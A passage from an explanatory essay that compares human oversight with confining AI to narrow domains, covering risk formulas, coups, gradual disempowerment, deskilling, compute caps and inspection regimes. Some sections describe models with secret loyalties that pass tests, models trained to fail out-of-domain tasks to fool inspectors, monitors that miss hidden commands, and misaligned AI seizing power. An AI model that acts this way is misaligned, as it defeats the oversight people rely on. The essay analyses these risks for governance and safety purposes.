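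The last two rows have similar results because the strategies' risks differ by one percentage point in both. Confinement is hard to justify when it is only slightly safer, even if oversight is quite dangerous. If confinement were no safer and obtained less of the benefit, it would always be the worse choice. But if good narrow systems obtained 90 percent of the benefit, confinement would be the better choice at any value of $L$.

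People can also reject both strategies and have no advanced AI. With the starting values, this is better than oversight if $L$ is more than about 17$V$, and better than confinement if $L$ is more than about 50$V$. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the full benefit would be good should therefore reject both strategies, unless they can make the risks much smaller.

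The formula assumes that all catastrophes are the same size and ignores smaller harms, such as scams or a local blackout. It adds up benefits and losses regardless of who receives them. It also treats $b$ and $p$ as independent, although an operator who reviews more of an agent's plans lowers both. One company's choice may hardly change $p$ if its competitors choose differently. Because nobody has measured any of the inputs, the formula is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for resolving it.

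### The value of waiting and the cost of delay

The formula also treats the choice as permanent, but people could use confined systems now and more general ones later. Aguirre argues that this favors waiting, because almost everyone can still enjoy AGI's benefits if people wait until they can build it safely, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone.

A variation on the example shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose the benefits of AI arrive evenly over 50 years, and people confine AI for the first ten years before switching to overseen general-purpose AI. Suppose also that safety research during those ten years cuts the overseen AI's chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 2 percent. People get half of the benefits for ten years and 90 percent for the other forty, which averages 82 percent. The ten years of confinement add a fifth of its 1 percent risk, bringing the total chance of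 catastrophe to 2.2 percent. Waiting then beats immediate oversight if $L$ is more than 1.9$V$, compared with 9$V$ for permanent confinement. But this relies on ten years of research making AI safer.

Many people would not live to see the benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 620 million over ten years. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may be right to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

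Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligent medicine would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If $x$ is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. This is the break-even formula with the full benefit of 1,360 extra years and a loss of 40 years, so $L$ is only 3 percent of $V$. Most of the work is done by the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

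Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
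| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, waiting has no benefit if the risk never falls, and a short wait is enough if it falls quickly. The longest delays in the table come from a high starting risk and fairly slow progress. Even in those cases, the best time to launch comes while the risk is still higher than most people would call safe. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch time at the point when the risk that everyone dies is down to about 19 percent.

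In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is to move quickly until developers have a system capable of AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers can learn more from testing the real system than from studying weaker ones, so each month of delay should reduce the risk most at that point. This supports intense human oversight just before wide deployment more than a long period of confinement earlier. Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire, for example if chips and algorithms kept improving during it and AI then advanced suddenly when it ended.

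These recommendations depend on counting only people alive today, as Bostrom acknowledges. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction and less to lose from a delay, because most future people will be born after the delay ends.

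In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström makes this objection and two others. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, so the model doesn't reflect what they want. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. The averaging in the simplest model makes the problem worse, because killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would count as roughly an even trade, which hardly anyone would accept.

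Progress in medicine would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that, without AGI, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry the same risk of dying first as waiting less than ten years does today. Confined medical AI might help bring this about, and it would then save lives directly and give researchers more time to make general systems safe.

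Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A superintelligence's treatments might face some of the same delays, but his model assumes that death rates fall as soon as the superintelligence is launched.

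## Misuse, concentration of power and dependence under each strategy

Someone with full control of an AI system can use it to hurt other people. Suppose the head of the grid company wants to punish a district that voted against the government. Engineers change the controller's settings so that its batteries stop supplying the district, and operators then disconnect customers there to cover the shortfall. People understand and approve every step, and the controller stays within its domain.

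Keeping AI under human control doesn't specify which humans have control, and confining it to a bounded domain doesn't specify what the domain is for. These gaps matter more for harms that someone chooses or that suit the people in charge than for loss of control, which hardly anyone wants.

### Misuse by users

Someone who wants a chemical weapon today could hire a team of chemists, but would need a lot of money and have to persuade them to do something plainly illegal. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre warns that AI could remove both obstacles by offering great capability and loyalty to almost anyone. The attacker would then be the system's overseer, and good oversight would only make the weapon more likely to work. Protection has to come from someone else, usually the company that runs the model, by refusing requests, keeping records and banning users.

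The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added such safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

These safeguards work only while the company controls every copy of the model. If it publishes the model's parameters, users can remove most of the safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back. Aguirre therefore wants strict limits on what companies may publish, like those on the details of nuclear weapons. He also expects any capability to spread in the long run, because AI is software and people find it useful.

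A narrow tool that anyone can copy may have no safeguards at all, but it helps with less of the job. Suppose that making a weapon takes five steps, and that a novice has a 30 percent chance of managing each one. A general-purpose model raises any lower chance to 60 percent. A narrow tool raises the chance for one step to 90 percent and does nothing for the other four. Now compare the novice with a specialist who has a 90 percent chance at four steps but only 10 percent at the fifth, which happens to be the one that the narrow tool can do. The chance of completing all five steps is:

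| Help available | Novice | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| General-purpose model without safeguards | 7.8% | 39% |
| General-purpose model that turns away 95% of attackers | 0.6% | 8.2% |
| Narrow tool that anyone can copy | 0.7% | 59% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why neither kind of system is always safer. General-purpose models increase the threat from novices the most, and good safeguards remove most of that increase. The narrow tool barely helps a novice but is the most dangerous option in the hands of a specialist who lacks only the skill it provides. Narrow models therefore still need access controls in fields such as drug discovery, where they can suggest toxic compounds. If someone steals or publishes the guarded model, the numbers in the row above it apply instead.

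Other kinds of misuse need only one skill, so a narrow system is enough. A fraudster can use a voice-imitation program, for example, to pose as somebody's daughter on the phone. Aguirre proposes laws against impersonation, liability for developers whose systems impersonate people, and ways to trace the origin of recordings and pictures. These measures would apply to both narrow and general systems.

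### How a few people could seize power

Anyone who seizes power in a country needs a great deal of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. They described three ways it could happen:

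- A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey that person above the law.
- Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. The models might behave normally in tests and pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build.
- A small group could have sole access to the most capable models and use them to plan, hack or design weapons before anyone else could respond.

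Misuse, concentration of power and dependence can all occur without an AI disobeying. The better a system follows its owner's instructions, the more useful it is for a coup.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order or let a government fall. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers to carry out illegal orders, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of the same AI model replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance is closer to 95 percent. The 0.6 percent figure understates the coup's chance of success, since officers imitate each other and a coup can survive a few refusals. Still, replacing many people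 with one model removes much of the variety that makes a refusal likely.

The same uniformity could prevent a coup. If the model reliably refused illegal orders, the plotters would lose all 100 officers at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. The training only helps if the plotters cannot undo it, so more than one group has to control changes to the model. Having more people watch the system's output does not replace that shared control if they all answer to the same leader.

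Limiting AI systems to narrow domains gives some protection against people plotting to seize power. A general-purpose agent could replace planners, lawyers, spies and officers, while a narrow system would replace only some of them and leave the plotters dependent on other people. But a government could still automate a large part of a security force's work with separate narrow tools for recognising faces, reading messages and flying armed drones. The risk of concentrated power therefore depends more on which domains a government automates than on how well engineers confine each system.

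Limits on access are more awkward because they defend well against misuse by outsiders but also give an advantage to whoever has access. Anthropic keeps dangerous skills from most criminals by reserving Mythos for approved organisations. If one company or government became the only approved user of much stronger models, it would have the sole access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Giving everyone the models' parameters would avoid this but bring back the problem of misuse. Aguirre also doubts that open models would spread power very far, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives.

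A middle course between secrecy and open release is to share access among institutions that can check one another, such as a legislature, courts, rival companies and independent auditors. Each would need enough access to notice what the others were doing. This is harder to arrange than either secrecy or open release, and it works only while the institutions stay independent.

People who tried to seize power with AI might lose it to the AI. They would have to trust the system with enough power to overcome everyone else, and they could not rely on the people they were overthrowing to help oversee it. A misaligned system would then face very little resistance.

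### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for their argument that people could lose power even if nobody tries to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well now, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason, which they think may matter more, is that these systems need people to do the work.

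For over a century, about 60 percent of the US economy's output has gone to pay for labour. Most people can buy things because someone needs their work. If companies replace workers with AI, the workers by default lose that income, along with the power to strike or to refuse a job in a harmful industry. Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from wages, so they would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people.

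Culture could change in a similar way. The need for enough living supporters has always limited ideologies that harm their followers. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideologies without that limit.

Each of these systems could in principle correct the others, but the correction can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence the law and public opinion.

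The outcome might be comfortable for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy and even get richer, but decide less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions.

Supervising each system does little about this. The grid company's operators could check their agent's work perfectly while the company cut its staff from 2,000 to 50. Companies that supervised their systems carefully would also be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't.

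The argument that confinement would help is stronger. Past machines automated particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines could not do. AI that stayed narrow might follow this pattern. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which productivity and wages both rise as machines take over more parts of people's jobs. Beyond some point in the model, AI replaces workers entirely, and wages collapse while productivity keeps rising. Confinement could keep an economy below that point if companies don't build a narrow system for nearly every task.

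Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI's autonomy in specific domains, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost because of a limit, the more companies gain by getting around it. Countries that kept the limits could also fall behind those that did not.

### Replies to the argument

Davidson, one of the three researchers who warned about AI-enabled coups, is sceptical that everyone would lose power if AI were technically aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own the companies, land and computers. All income would go to those owners unless AI systems earned some themselves, which governments could tax. He therefore thinks the likely result is extreme inequality, with a few people keeping most of the power. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite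 technically aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

He also asks how the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose their own power. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, they are few enough to strike a deal, and a gradual process would give them time to respond. Handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

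Ownership may be less secure than this suggests. It depends on a state that enforces property rights, and people who lose their savings can recover if they can still work, but not if they have no other income. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. However, British monarchs lost much of their power through civil war, revolution and the threat of more, which looks more like an open struggle than a gradual loss of control.

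Even if Davidson is right, most people would lose their influence, and someone with no shares in an AI company might not care much whether power had gone to a few hundred owners or to nobody in particular. The disagreement matters more for deciding what to do. If a few people would keep control, the priority is to stop them from taking too much of it, but if nobody would, even breaking up the largest companies could leave the underlying pressures in place.

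Political rights might protect people who own no property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and suggests redistribution to those who lose their jobs. This answers the economic part of the argument better than the political part, because people can keep the vote while politicians rely on AI to write and explain the laws, and an automated police force could stop protests before they grew.

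Another proposal is to give AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts, so that they have reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) sets out when this would fail. Let $d$ be how much an AI depends on people, $c$ the cost to it of a conflict, and $h$ the share of resources that people need. Legal rights protect people only while

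$$d + c > h$$

As AI improves, $d$ falls towards zero, and protection then depends on conflict remaining costly. The result applies to AI that wants people's resources and does not care about people, so it is more relevant to loss of control than to obedient systems.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection. Accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how one change reinforces another, but leave out how people resist. Public reactions depend on what people believe is coming, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might therefore organise against it long before it could.

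Jedlička is probably right that a society would not slide into irrelevance without serious opposition, but the opposition might lose, and the conflict could do harm. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and argues that the most serious disruption may come from reactions to that prospect as well as from the technology itself.

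### Dependence and loss of skill

People can also lose power over AI by forgetting how to do the work it does for them. The best-known measurement of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the live video.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four centres in Poland, some before the centres introduced it and some after it had become routine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. It treats the drop as a signal and not as proof, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

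A larger trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more:

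| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill could fade once doctors work alone again. But their trial can't rule out a moderate lasting loss. The uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

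Whether a hospital comes out ahead depends on how often it uses the AI. Take the Polish fall of 6 percentage points at face value, and combine it with a randomised trial by Wang and colleagues in which AI raised adenoma detection from 20.3 to 29.1 percent, a gain of 8.8 points. If a fraction $f$ of examinations use AI, the hospital finds more adenomas overall when

$$8.8f > 6(1-f)$$

which means using AI in more than about 41 percent of examinations. These figures come from different hospitals, so the threshold is only a rough guide. For doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing measurable from AI, any loss of skill would make the hospital worse off.

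Confining AI to bounded domains does not prevent loss of skill, which can occur even with a colonoscopy tool that marks spots on a video, about as narrow as medical AI gets. Confinement does limit the loss to one task, while a general-purpose assistant could weaken many skills at once. Loss of skill is a bigger problem for human oversight, because overseers need those skills to notice mistakes and take over. If power grid operators can no longer manage without AI, switching it off would also do more harm.

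Skills can disappear before an organisation installs the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in training for jobs they think AI will soon do. If young engineers no longer train as grid operators, practice days for current staff won't provide replacements when those staff retire.

### Aguirre's remedies

Aguirre thinks the most important way to prevent concentration of power is to avoid building AGI or superintelligence, because such systems could directly replace people and whole organisations. For other AI, he proposes changing who owns it and whom it serves.

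Governments or non-profit organisations could develop AI for the public, much as Mozilla develops a web browser. A public fund could own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. Companies could pay the people whose writing and other work they use to train models, which Aguirre calls "data dignity". Everyone could also have an AI assistant with a fiduciary duty to put its user's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. The assistant might, for example, point out a clause in a contract that favours the company.

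Aguirre acknowledges that there are few real examples of AI development in the public interest to learn from, that paying for data goes against the business models of large technology companies and would need legal action, and that only some governments could tax AI companies enough to build up a fund. He also thinks assistants are likely to become less loyal by default. Under public development, a government that owns the best AI could use it against its citizens, a risk he does not resolve. He says democratic oversight would have to prevent this, but AI might weaken that oversight.

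Kulveit has doubts about loyal assistants even if they work as intended. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. A person who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit it, because both sides rely on human brains. But a cheap assistant would probably lose to a model running on far more computing power. A company's systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal assistants would have to reconcile their users' conflicting wishes.

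Kulveit still thinks it is better for people to have such assistants than for only companies and states to have them. But he concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, which is hard to guarantee if the state no longer needs them.

Loyal assistants also fit poorly with strict confinement. To protect someone against employers, shops, landlords and officials, an assistant has to understand many subjects and act on what it finds. A company could confine it to advice, or offer separate assistants for contracts and medical bills, but either limit would leave the user without help against some powerful organisation. A fully loyal assistant, however, would help a fraudster commit fraud. Aguirre would limit what assistants can do according to the risk, so somebody other than the user would still have to set those limits.

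### The harms compared

The table sets these harms beside loss of control.

| Harm | Human control | Confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by users | Helps if the provider can refuse requests; fails if attackers get their own copy | Limits help to one skill; fails if that skill is dangerous |
| Seizure of power | Helps if independent groups share control; makes things worse if a few people hold it | Leaves plotters needing other people, unless narrow tools cover policing and war |
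| Gradual disempowerment | Does little, because every system may already be doing as instructed | Keeps human work valuable for longer; competition wears the limits away |
| Loss of skill | Depends on the skills that AI use may erode | Restricts the loss to one task but does not prevent it |
| Loss of control | Works while overseers can understand and stop the system | Works while the boundary holds and narrow systems do not combine into a general one |

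## Whether either strategy survives competition, and how it could be enforced

Both strategies put whoever adopts them first at a disadvantage. A company that makes its agent wait for approval works more slowly than one that doesn't, and a company that sells only narrow systems turns away customers who want help with other tasks. If rivals accept no such limits, either company may lose business without making the world much safer.

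Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains why this pressure grows as AI improves. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process cannot save more time than that step took. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed of the decision.

Suppose the grid company's agent takes ten minutes to write a switching plan, an operator takes ten minutes to check it, and the agent cannot start the next plan until the check is over. Dropping the check would double the agent's output. If a new version of the agent writes a plan in one minute, each plan takes 11 minutes with the check instead of 20, so making the agent ten times as fast less than doubles the output. Dropping the check would now multiply output by eleven. The operator works just as well as before, but the gain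 from removing the operator has risen from a factor of two to a factor of eleven.

Branwen expects organisations to accept AI that is worse than a person in several respects if it is fast or cheap enough. The person may also eventually stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Branwen also describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, while the pace of operations was slowly reducing those people to approving decisions without real scrutiny.

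Customers push in the same direction, because they usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly explains that AI companies build agents because users want them and the business case is good.

Branwen concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. His argument is also mainly about autonomy. The grid company's balancing controller already acts alone, so the company would gain no speed by replacing it with a general-purpose agent. Competition threatens confinement more through cost, since one general model can do hundreds of small jobs that would not each justify the cost of a separate system.

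### Microsoft's commitment and its products

Microsoft is a useful test because it publicly promised restraint and then had to sell products. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman committed Microsoft's AI division to domain-specific systems with real restrictions on autonomy. He told Semafor that developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control, which he called "a very tough tradeoff" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

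Albergotti also thought the policy could make commercial sense, because many of Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. Businesses have to customise and supervise unpredictable models before they can trust them with important work. But Suleyman acknowledged a "collective action problem", because less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and operate more freely.

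Seven months later, Microsoft announced seven models of its own. Five of them work with images or speech, which fits the commitment well, but the flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, does not fit it well. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of the launch speech, reports that the model scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest and calls that contest the key measure of "general-purpose reasoning abilities".

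The flagship is less capable than the best contemporary models. Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026) describes it as a midsized model meant to compete more on cost than power, and The Decoder's *Build 2026* puts it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model. The gap could be the sacrifice of capability that Suleyman had in mind. But it could equally exist because this is Microsoft's first reasoning model, and Suleyman promised a rapid increase in computing power and capabilities over the following year.

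On the same day, Microsoft (2026) introduced Scout as "your always-on personal agent". UC Today's *Microsoft Scout and the Agentic Upgrade Coming to Teams and M365* reports that chief executive Satya Nadella called it the first of the "Autopilots", agents that "work autonomously, with their own identity, and act on your behalf". Scout does office jobs such as preparing for meetings. Even these harmless-sounding jobs are hard to describe as a bounded domain, because they involve email and calendars, which touch almost every part of a company.

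Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, writes that Microsoft's systems "must remain tools", accountable to human oversight. Customers can then specialise a model by training it further on records of their own work, which Microsoft calls Frontier Tuning. By Microsoft's figures, a model tuned for Excel matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times as efficient, and one tuned for the consultancy McKinsey did better work than GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost.

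If those figures also hold outside Microsoft, they are evidence against the idea that competition always favours the most general system, because a specialised one can win customers on price. But a model tuned for one job can still do others, and Microsoft promotes the tuned models as custom agents. Microsoft also lets developers change the models' parameters, which makes it harder for the company to preserve any limits it trained into them.

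Microsoft's controls on its models and agents are mostly tools for oversight:

- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), in its February version, assesses models for specific high-risk capabilities, so a very broad model can pass if it lacks them.
- Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation in September on a code of conduct for its models.
- In November, Microsoft extended the systems that let customers identify and govern their agents and limit what they cost, according to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026).

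That same month, Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability while Microsoft was bringing agents to Windows 11, as *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) points out. Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's superintelligence team, had described its plans in August. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) summarises them as building its own frontier models, tuning them for particular industries and becoming self-sufficient.

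Microsoft has therefore moved from confinement towards human control of general systems. One company's example cannot prove Branwen's argument, and outsiders can't tell whether rivals forced the change, especially since the 2025 plan already included an AI companion that could help with nearly anything. Still, the restriction on autonomy, which lasted about seven months, was the part of the commitment that Branwen would have expected to fail.

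### What an inspector could measure from outside

A rule that binds every company would remove the disadvantage of being the first to hold back. Aguirre (2025, Chapter 8) argues that governments would have to stop companies and then make agreements to stop themselves. He distinguishes what governments must prohibit, mainly runaway development towards superintelligence, from what they must manage, the powerful general AI that already exists. A prohibition needs a precise definition of what is banned and a practical way to check compliance. It also has to be international, since a developer can get around a local ban by moving.

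Aguirre would start with computing hardware. Software costs nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but the chips used to train and run the most capable AI are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. He compares them to enriched uranium, with the advantage that a chip can contain its own security. Many phones already refuse to run unapproved operating systems, and similar features in AI chips would allow a regulator to use four controls:

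- Location: a chip works differently, or not at all, outside an approved place.
- Connections: a chip communicates only with chips on an approved list, which limits the size of the group.
- Metering: a chip performs a fixed amount of work and then needs new permission.
- Speed: a model cannot run faster than a set rate.

These controls could serve either strategy. If permission had to be renewed daily, for example, a regulator could stop a model within a day by refusing renewal, without entering the building. Human control requires this kind of off switch. A speed limit would give overseers more time to follow what a system does.

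In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes three legal measures to go with the hardware. The first caps computing at $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations to train a model and $10^{20}$ per second to run it. The second is strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Each company involved could owe the full damages. The third is licensing, with stricter requirements for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. Narrow and passive systems would escape the strictest rules, which would give companies a financial reason to choose confinement.

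Liability works better for accidents than for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth £100 billion is considering an agent with a 1 percent chance of causing £10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £100 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so it expects to pay at most £1 billion. If it expects a £5 billion profit, it still has a reason to go ahead. Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for more of the expected damage, but no insurer could cover the whole loss, so catastrophic risks have to be limited by caps and licences.

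The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under an earlier name, proposed much stricter limits in a draft treaty published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and monitor those above $10^{22}$. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the treaty would ban another training run of that size.

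Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a registered facility. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. A small group that hid sixteen H100s would therefore need about 18 days of training to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the ban.

Training methods also improve, which weakens any fixed cap. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, then after two years a developer could train a model within the same cap that would have taken nine times as much computing at the start. The draft treaty would therefore ban research into more capable and more efficient methods. Inspectors would then have to monitor what researchers are working on, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

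### Whether an outsider can recognise a narrow model

A computing cap limits the size of a model, not the range of tasks it can attempt. A huge weather model could exceed the cap while a small general-purpose chatbot stays under it. The draft treaty allows exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but somebody has to decide whether a supposed medical model really is one.

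An inspector could test the model on tasks outside its field. With 300 varied tasks, a model that could do one in a hundred such tasks would escape notice only about 5 percent of the time. But the test is easy to cheat. A company could put a general model behind software that permits only one kind of task, as Microsoft did with MAI-DxO. A developer could also train a model to fail tasks outside its field that it is able to do.

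The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest a better test, because retraining restored suppressed knowledge much faster than it taught a model new knowledge. An inspector could retrain a copy of the supposedly narrow model on material from other fields and measure how fast it improved. If it could program well after very little retraining, it probably had that ability already.

Training data would be the clearest evidence of whether a model is narrow or general. AlphaFold's protein sequences, for example, are easy to distinguish from the general text used to train a chatbot. But an inspector would need the data, a copy of the model and some assurance that the model was trained on that data, and the company would have to allow this. An outsider can count chips but cannot reliably tell a narrow model from a general one, so enforcing confinement takes almost as much access to a company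 as enforcing oversight does.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An inspector checking human oversight has to know whether staff understand what they approve, whether the stop button works, and what managers do when somebody raises a concern, none of which a chip can record.

Two companies began giving outsiders internal access in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

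OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some of these limits are reasonable. If an evaluator discovers that a company's monitoring software ignores commands hidden in a certain type of file, publishing the file type would help attackers, so the company should be able to remove it from the report. But readers may then be unable to judge how serious the gap is. A delay of a few weeks could also cause a report to miss the release of the model it describes, when it would be most useful.

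The evaluators have less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank cannot refuse examiners, and the agency that sends them can order it to change its practices. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, whose main power is to publish. The evaluators also watch the companies that build models, while much of human oversight happens at the companies that use them. They would not see the grid company's operators, and the European duty to give such operators effective oversight does not begin until December 2027.

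### Three proposals in the US Congress

Congress could turn such invitations into legal requirements. By 4 December 2026 its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication Transformer. The proposals, none of which is law, would all create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

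| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Which strategy it serves |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Human control, through evaluation and the power to block a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Human control, through a decision about whether to release the system at all |
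| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, and permits limits on how fast capabilities grow | Mainly human control, with some encouragement for confinement |

None of the three would require AI to be narrow. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to favouring confinement, because a developer faces less liability for a system that can take only a few actions. The Act's possible limit on capability growth resembles what Altman and Brockman proposed for OpenAI, except that the government would set it.

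The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to giving evaluators the position of bank examiners. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

### What the United States and China have said

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and companies often cite foreign rivals as a reason not to slow down. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these were. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

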